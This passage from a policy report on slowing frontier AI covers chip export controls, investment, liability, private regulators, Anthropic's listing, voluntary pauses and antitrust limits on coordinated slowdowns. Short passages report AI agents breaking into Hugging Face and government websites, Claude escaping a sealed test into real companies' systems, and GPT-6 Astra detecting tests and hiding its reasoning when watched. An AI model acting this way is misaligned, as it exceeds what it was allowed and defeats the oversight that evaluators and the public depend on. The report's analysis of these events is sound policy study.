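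The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027, which suggests that Chinese customers rented a great deal. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If she is right, the controls would change who gets chips but not reduce how many the world uses. They would slow Chinese developers and might slightly speed up American ones.

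### China's own chips

Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of new AI compute, measured by the chips' rated speed. This was largely because Nvidia's legal exports stopped. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says the share could be around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

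Beijing gives its chipmakers money and reserves customers for them. CNA cites a report that officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips to run finished models, which weaker chips can do. Chinese companies have also looked for foreign products that the controls permit. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is about fifteen times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October.

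### Time gained or dependence lost

One reading of this record is that the controls slowed China down. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips, but adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips raises it only to about 9%. American companies also had far more money to spend, so the controls can't explain the whole gap.

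Prices are more direct evidence of a shortage. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. If smugglers had met demand, the price would not have risen so far. China's own import limits also contributed, so the increase doesn't show how much of the shortage was due to US export controls.

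Chinese developers have described the same shortage. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Such statements may be partly an appeal for government help, but the companies' willingness to pay high prices for chips suggests that the shortage is real.

The controls may instead have encouraged Chinese companies to become more efficient and less dependent. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower links, and wrote software that reduced the time the chips spent waiting for data. Chinese models have also stayed closer to American ones than their share of compute would suggest. *US vs China* cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index that put the performance gap at 2.7 percentage points in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023. But such gaps shrink automatically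 as both sides approach a test's maximum score, and Epoch AI's estimates of the lag in months show no steady decline.

DeepSeek might have made many of the same efficiency improvements without export controls, because efficiency also helps developers who can buy any chip, and followers can learn from the leaders' models and papers. It is also unclear whether the controls increased Chinese chip production. China was subsidising chipmakers years before 2022, and Huawei's larger share of a restricted market doesn't show that it makes more chips than it otherwise would have. Kress has warned that Chinese chipmakers could disrupt the global industry in the long term (The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*), but Nvidia profits if Washington believes this and allows more exports.

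Both readings could be right about different periods. Suppose the controls keep Chinese developers a year further behind until 2030, but also lead China to become self-sufficient in advanced chips in 2035 instead of 2040, ending Washington's leverage over its chip supply five years sooner. That trade-off would probably be acceptable to people who expect the most dangerous AI before 2030, but not to those who expect it in the late 2030s.

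Ideally, researchers would compare China with a China that had faced no controls. They could approximate this by comparing Chinese developers with similarly funded ones elsewhere, such as Mistral, that can buy any chip. If scarcity drives efficiency, the Chinese developers' advantage in performance per unit of compute should have grown since 2022. For chips, researchers could compare restricted products with older ones that China may still import freely. If the controls speed up domestic substitution, Chinese suppliers should have gained more ground in the restricted products than their progress before 2022 would predict.

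The rule on rented chips may provide a better test of delay. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on foreign data centres, and many of them could lose access in early 2027. Others mostly use chips inside China. If the controls slow developers down, those that relied on foreign data centres should fall behind the others over the following year or so. Researchers would need to know which developers rent which chips, and the companies mostly keep that secret.

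## How markets speed up and slow down AI development

Export controls change who gets AI chips, but the number of chips made worldwide depends mostly on what buyers will pay. Buyers pay because they expect AI to be profitable. When investors fund compute, developers can use it to build better models, which customers pay to use. That revenue can then attract more investment. This cycle can also reverse if customers spend less than investors expected, or if the money can't buy enough chips and electricity.

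### Investment and revenue

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the most on AI data centres. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers) was about $410 billion in 2025. After reporting first-quarter results, they planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives a slightly higher figure for their October forecasts and thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Part of the increase comes from higher component prices rather than from buying more components.

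Figures for developers' revenue are less reliable than those for capital expenditure.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four companies, 2025 | about $410 billion | Company results |
| The same, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts in October |
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Prospectus; such quarterly figures are normally unaudited |
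| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source |

Anthropic published its figures before it listed its shares in November 2026. It had a strong reason to be accurate, because investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, with the third quarter 47% above the second. Those numbers imply that revenue grew by roughly 140% from the first quarter to the second, so growth was still fast in the third quarter but had slowed a great deal.

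The figure for OpenAI comes from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which says OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had already reported nearly $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it can differ a lot from actual revenue for the year.

Long contracts keep the loop going even when a developer has doubts. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A developer with such contracts still has to pay for its compute if it slows training, so a pause costs it much more than the lost sales.

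Suppliers also invest in their own customers. The chipmakers and compute sellers AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC were among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. These investments speed up construction while the industry grows. In a downturn, the suppliers would lose sales and their stakes would lose value, so they would have less to invest just when developers needed it.

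### Shortages of memory and power

According to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026), Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027 and was earning a record margin of 72%. Such profits encourage memory makers to expand, but a new factory takes years to build. Until new factories open, the memory goes to whoever pays most. A shortage therefore slows the industry as a whole but may help the richest developers stay ahead.

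New electricity supply is also slow to arrive. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 began operating nearly five years after requesting a grid connection. Data-centre developers can avoid some of the wait by installing their own gas turbines, though these are also scarce. Local opposition is another obstacle. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) suggests that a movement against data centres may have helped the Democrats win the midterm elections.

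These delays have so far reduced spending only slightly. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. The delays matter more for profits, because servers lose value while they wait for power. Google expects its servers to last six years. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on servers with that life and its investors want a return of 8% a year:

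| Case | Yearly income needed, after running costs |
|---|---|
| Servers earn for all six years | $21.6 billion |
| Investors want 12% instead of 8% | $24.3 billion |
| Servers stand idle for the first year | $27.0 billion |

In this example, a year without electricity hurts the investment about twice as much as a four-percentage-point rise in the return investors demand. A year without customers would hurt it as much as a year without electricity.

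### Slow customers

Most firms are taking up AI gradually. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The consultancy McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%.

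AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI, probably because a few kinds of customer spend heavily. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from Claude Code, a tool for programmers. As long as those customers keep buying more, other firms' hesitation to adopt AI slows its effect on the rest of the economy but does little to slow frontier development. That hesitation would slow frontier development too if investors lost patience.

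Customers could also punish careless developers by leaving, but recent evidence that they do is weak. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) cites reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked government websites. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the third quarter, and OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated. Both might have grown faster without the incidents, but customers did not visibly leave in large numbers.

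The victims of these break-ins were mostly outsiders, which may explain why customers stayed. Customers have good reason to leave a company that leaks their data or gives them bad advice, but much less reason to leave one that harms strangers, especially if its product is the best available. The need to keep customers' trust therefore restrains AI companies mainly when the customers themselves would be harmed.

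### Doubtful investors

Investors worry that AI won't earn enough to repay its cost. The Nasdaq stock index, which includes many technology companies, fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In early October, prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares thought the company might be worth $2 trillion, but by mid-November they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

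A lower valuation makes it more expensive for a company to raise money. To raise $80 billion, a company worth $2 trillion has to sell about 4% of itself, while one worth $1.2 trillion has to sell nearly 7%. The doubts made raising money more expensive for Anthropic, but it could still raise a large amount, completing the largest initial public offering in history.

The four largest spenders have been able to ignore sceptical shareholders because their older businesses paid for most of the construction. Meta's shares fell by more than 6% when it raised its spending plans in April, but in October it raised the lower end of its forecast again. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, controls most of its votes. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its budget by a similar amount on the same day as Meta, and its shares rose by 6.6% because its cloud business was growing quickly. Investors evidently judged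 each company's results rather than turning against AI spending in general.

That independence is shrinking. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money they have left after running their businesses and paying for new assets, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. If the four companies keep increasing their spending, they will have to borrow more or sell shares, and the opinions of lenders and shareholders will matter more than they did in 2025.

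### Why liability deters too little

Courts can slow reckless development by making companies pay for the harm they cause, which works reasonably well for moderate harms. If a developer expects to pay $50 million when its model helps somebody break into a hospital, it will spend up to $50 million times the chance of a break-in to prevent one.

The incentive fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets. A firm can pay no more than its assets, because it then goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose only what they invested. A firm with $100 billion of assets that causes $10 trillion of harm therefore pays for at most 1% of it. A precaution that reduced the chance of this catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10 billion to society but only $100 million to the firm, so a firm that considered only its own losses would refuse to spend $1 billion on it.

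Larger companies have more to lose, but a developer's market value overstates what victims could collect. Much of that value reflects expected future profit, which would disappear after a catastrophe. Victims would also have to prove what caused their losses, which is hard when a third party has altered an open-weight model. They could not sue at all if the disaster had destroyed the courts.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should be liable for harm from dangerous AI systems even if nobody can show that they were careless. He also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe.

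Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and better testing would prevent both. Its developer has $100 billion, so a catastrophe would leave $9.9 trillion unpaid. At a 0.01% chance, that is an expected shortfall of $990 million. If a court would add $99 billion to the damages for the accident, which has a 1% chance, the developer's expected liability would rise by the same $990 million. The developer would then face the full expected cost of both.

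The example also shows the method's difficulties. The punitive damages are 990 times the actual harm, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten times the harm or more would rarely be constitutional. A jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and an estimate ten times too high would make the damages ten times too high. The method also needs a smaller accident from the same cause to happen before the catastrophe, because otherwise liability would come too late.

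Damages of $99 billion would nearly bankrupt this developer, and a smaller one could not pay them. Weil would therefore require developers of dangerous systems to buy liability insurance. An insurer would charge more for riskier models and might insist on inspections before covering them, so a developer would pay for the risk before any harm occurred. But the insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. All of that capital would cover about 7% of a $10 trillion loss.

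Another objection is that liability could slow AI down too much. Since developers can't charge for all the benefits of their work, making them pay for all the harm could lead them to abandon some projects that would do more good than harm. They might also fall behind developers in countries with more lenient courts. These drawbacks seem acceptable for systems that could kill millions of people, but they are harder to justify for a chatbot that gives poor tax advice.

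Insurers have started by limiting their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard contract terms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm from generative AI from ordinary business policies. Specialist insurers sell cover for some of the same risks. Armilla arranges policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI product performs worse than promised. A company that has to buy separate cover, or go without, has another reason to adopt AI slowly. These changes do little to restrain frontier training, because the policies concern ordinary business losses and no American law requires developers to insure against a catastrophe.

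### Competing private regulators

Governments often can't write technical rules as fast as AI changes, and rules written by the industry leave public questions to companies. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way around both problems. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. It would work as follows:

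1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve those results.
3. Every company in the field must hire one of them, and may switch to another.
4. The private regulator inspects the company, sets requirements and can impose fines.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

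Private regulators would compete on price and convenience, but their licences would stop them from competing on leniency. They would also have a reason to invent better tests. For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark suggest that licensed firms could test whether a model can be made to help with biological weapons, and that government-appointed experts would judge whether the firms' methods were good enough. A company might get an answer faster from a licensed firm than from a ministry, so the system could speed up the release of safe models while holding back dangerous ones.

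The proposal is more convincing for frequent harms, such as car accidents, than for catastrophes that have never occurred. A government that counts car accidents can soon discover that one regulator's clients have too many. Without a similar record for catastrophes, the government could let a lenient regulator keep its licence for years. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2008. The banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the top ratings turned out to be badly wrong. With only about five frontier developers, each private regulator would also depend heavily on one or two clients.

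Paying private regulators carefully might help them restrain unsafe AI development. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model in which AI companies and private regulators gradually copy whatever strategies have paid best. If the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave just well enough to avoid being caught, and the regulators stop earning enough to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. The government would still need to find out about these failures.

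Independence is also difficult because many of the people able to judge frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, and may own shares in those companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests requiring private regulators' staff to sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards and limiting the proportion of staff they make up. Anthropic's listing has made the problem more urgent, since it was expected to create thousands of millionaires among current and former employees.

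California adopted parts of this idea in September 2026. Its SB 813 creates a scheme for approving "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it the first such framework in the country. A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law. Illinois also enacted a law on private AI auditing, SB 315, in 2026.

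| | Regulatory markets | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must AI companies hire a private overseer? | Yes | No | No, it regulates auditors |
| How does the state approve overseers? | Licence, based on results | Designation, based on expertise | Registration |
| When does approval begin? | – | State must set criteria by January 2028 | Auditors must register from January 2029 |
| Can overseers give companies orders? | Yes | No | No |

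*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) expressly lets companies operate without an audit. A company may pay its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone later sues the company, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

An earlier version of the bill offered developers much more protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Many developers would probably have paid for certification to get that protection, even if no law required it. But they would have preferred whichever certifier approved models most readily, and victims would have found it harder to win in court. A later draft, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits. The final definition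 of an audit covers only the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The independence rules also became weaker. The first version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company for a year after auditing it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit. An auditor could therefore still go easy on a company in the hope of a well-paid job there afterwards.

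California has created a market in which private bodies can sell assessments, but not the demand that Hadfield and Clark's proposal depends on. Insurers and large customers might create some demand by insisting on audits. Amodei has asked Congress to go further and require tests by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, with the power to block a dangerous model. He also said companies that comply should remain liable for harm.

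### Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to list its shares when they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Public shareholders usually want growth, so a listing might push a company to release models sooner. Anthropic's structure limits that pressure. Its seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Other shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust.

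Shareholders can still sell their shares. A falling share price would reduce the value of employees' pay and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study of 32 very large listings in which more than half of the companies' share prices fell by at least 50% at some point in the first year. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of both humanity and shareholders. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might put some investors off, but the shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day.

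In the short term, the listing may have given Anthropic more freedom to slow down. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and selling new shares raised about $105 billion more before fees. The total is over three times the $69.8 billion in compute and other commitments due within a year. Its later commitments will require far more revenue, but Anthropic took them on before it had public shareholders.

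Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This is some evidence that the company could still show restraint with public shareholders. But it may have decided on the delay before the shares began trading, and smaller research projects continued. A six-week delay also costs much less than withholding a finished model that customers want to buy, which Anthropic has not yet had to defend to its new shareholders.

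## Attempts by AI companies to slow down together

Anthropic's six-week delay was one of several attempts by frontier companies in 2026 to restrain themselves. These attempts are the best available evidence on whether competitors can slow down without a law forcing them to. Each attempt's value as evidence depends on what the company promised, what it did, who could check, and whether its rivals did the same.

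### Pledges and pauses before September

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. Earlier versions had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already given itself a similar exception. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

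Each exception is reasonable for the company that makes it, since stopping may achieve little if careless companies carry on. But if every company allows itself to lower its standards to match a rival's, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival will always refuse. That may be right, but a sincere company would make the same offer in a stag hunt, where cooperation works only if everyone joins. Such a pledge becomes useful once someone can confirm that all the others have joined, which nobody could do in mid-2026.

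In July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They couldn't commit their employers to anything, but companies compete hard for researchers and have reason to listen to them. Amodei says that when recruits accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This may spread practices that burden a company less than losing good researchers would, but there is no sign yet that it has spread a pause.

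The training pauses began in August, after AI agents reached computers outside their tests. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* recounts that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Claude escaped from a supposedly sealed test and entered the systems of three real companies. The table lists the main things OpenAI and Anthropic held back during the year.

| Company and start | What it held back | For how long |
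|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | A few weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
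| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

Outsiders can see whether a company has released a model but not whether it has paused training, so they mostly depend on the company's account. Rivals did not match these pauses. The two companies' August pauses overlapped because both had recently had accidents, and they had no agreement to stop together. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

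A pause also does little if the company goes ahead regardless of what it learns. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra found that about half the time, it could tell it was being tested. When they told the model that somebody was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The extra weeks may still have improved OpenAI's security, which was one of the reasons for the pause.

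### The September essay and the White House accord

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the whole industry to improve models more slowly. His main concern was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over large numbers of computers. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

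The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps to its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
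3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis also replied in agreement. Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Within a day, the heads of four rival companies had endorsed a slower pace and two of the companies had promised access for evaluators, but none had accepted a limit on its own progress.

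Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This finding would be unwelcome to a company that wanted to appear to be slowing down, which suggests that evaluators can report facts that companies would rather not publicise.

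But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, because both have trade secrets to protect. To judge whether a company was keeping to a future agreement on pace, evaluators would need to see the training methods that determine how fast it is advancing, but companies would want to hide those methods.

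On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but none of these limits how fast a company may advance. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its main advantage over the September replies is that more companies signed the same text. An auditor could also find that a company had ignored its own rules, but the company would face only embarrassment.

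### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced the six-week delay in a second essay. He said no security incident had caused it, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January. The company had also moved more than 100 employees from capability research to alignment and security and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

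Anthropic decided to delay training a new model before its stock listing. Tech Trenches found this in the prospectus of 26 October, where the company told investors it had recently put off the training "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic very probably did postpone something, because a false prospectus carries legal risk. But outsiders cannot confirm the original starting date, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough.

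Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that the delay didn't greatly worry investors. The rise doesn't show that they liked the delay, because MSCI, an index provider, was adding the shares to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy them.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers if they kept up their pace. Like any pause by a single company, it would probably delay the frontier by less than six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Amodei, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. No other company announced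 a matching delay.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, and compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is apt, because a fixed wait matters more as AI becomes better at research. Suppose developing the next model would take *N* days with the old model's help, and the new model makes research *k* times as fast. If researchers must use the old model for the first *w* days, the work takes

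*w* + (*N* − *w*) ÷ *k*

days. The table uses invented values, with *N* at 180.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

A 60-day wait makes the work take a third longer if its speed has doubled, and four times as long if its speed has increased tenfold. The rule would therefore restrain development only slightly while AI gives researchers modest help, and most in the case Amodei fears.

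The wait has a large exemption for alignment and security work, for which Anthropic's staff may use the new model immediately. Many results are useful for both safety and capability. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and also help researchers train a stronger one. Anthropic decides how to classify each project, and an evaluator without full access would struggle to check that decision. If the wait became law, a regulator would have the same difficulty at every company.

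### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. They want frontier companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to raise each limit only when a company shows that its safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI therefore made few commitments that anyone could hold it to, and competitors had nothing specific to match.

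They did suggest a measure, *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next. The geometric mean is 1/4, so its perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's scores.

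Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, but companies would have to agree on how to calculate it. Suppose two models give the same passage an overall probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 4, while one that splits it into 50 has a perplexity of 16. Measuring by character instead of by token would solve this. It would be harder to account for improvements that don't come from predicting text better. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and access to other software can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a dangerous system.

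### Competition law and agreements on pace

Any binding agreement between these companies would have to comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own for any reason, but agreeing with rivals to slow down is legally risky because competitors who jointly hold back their products can harm customers as a cartel does.

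Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests largely on the essay and the replies to it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). They claim that the four companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

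CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' central argument, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". A 1978 Supreme Court decision gives this argument some force. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous, and said that such arguments were for Congress. A court could treat a private pact to slow down AI the same way, however serious the danger.

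The subscribers still have to prove that an agreement exists. Four chief executives said publicly that the industry should slow down, but none named a date, a limit or a model their company would hold back. Courts generally require evidence of a commitment to act together, not just similar opinions or behaviour.

The subscribers would also find it hard to prove harm. They would have to show what models they would have had without the alleged pact, and the companies did not visibly hold back. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 four days after the suit began, and the three big releases of November followed. These releases help the companies' defence, but relying on them may be embarrassing because they are also evidence that the September promises changed little.

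Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage cooperation. Successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and a company's lawyers may advise against discussing the pace of development at all while the case continues.

### Safety information and commercial decisions

Amodei had expected legal trouble, and in September he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much broader request by AI companies to Congress and regulators, for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The companies disagree about whether they need a waiver to discuss safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one.

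Current and former officials from both parties mostly opposed an exemption:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep rivals out.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with a concern. He was considering new guidance, but said in September that no company had asked for a meeting (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*).
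- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products and make no exception for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who used to hold Woodward's post, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

These views are compatible with each other, and with Amodei's concern, because they are partly about different activities. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signs of a particular intrusion. Mondaq explains that this is a good model for sharing flaws in AI models, but that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their release dates or the pace of development. The more closely a form of cooperation affects what customers can buy, the greater the legal risk:

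| Cooperation | Example | Main legal concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threats and flaws | A common scale for how badly a user has defeated a model's safeguards | Commercial secrets passing between rivals |
| Common tests | The same test of hacking ability at each company | Large companies may design tests that suit them |
| Common safeguards | No release until a model refuses to help design pathogens | The rule may delay or exclude a competitor's product |
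| A limit on pace | A fixed wait between one model and the next | The companies directly restrict competition |

Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale like the one in the first row. The middle rows are harder to judge. aicentral argues in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model can pass it. The agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors could have helped, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. The Trump administration invited comments on a replacement until May 2026.

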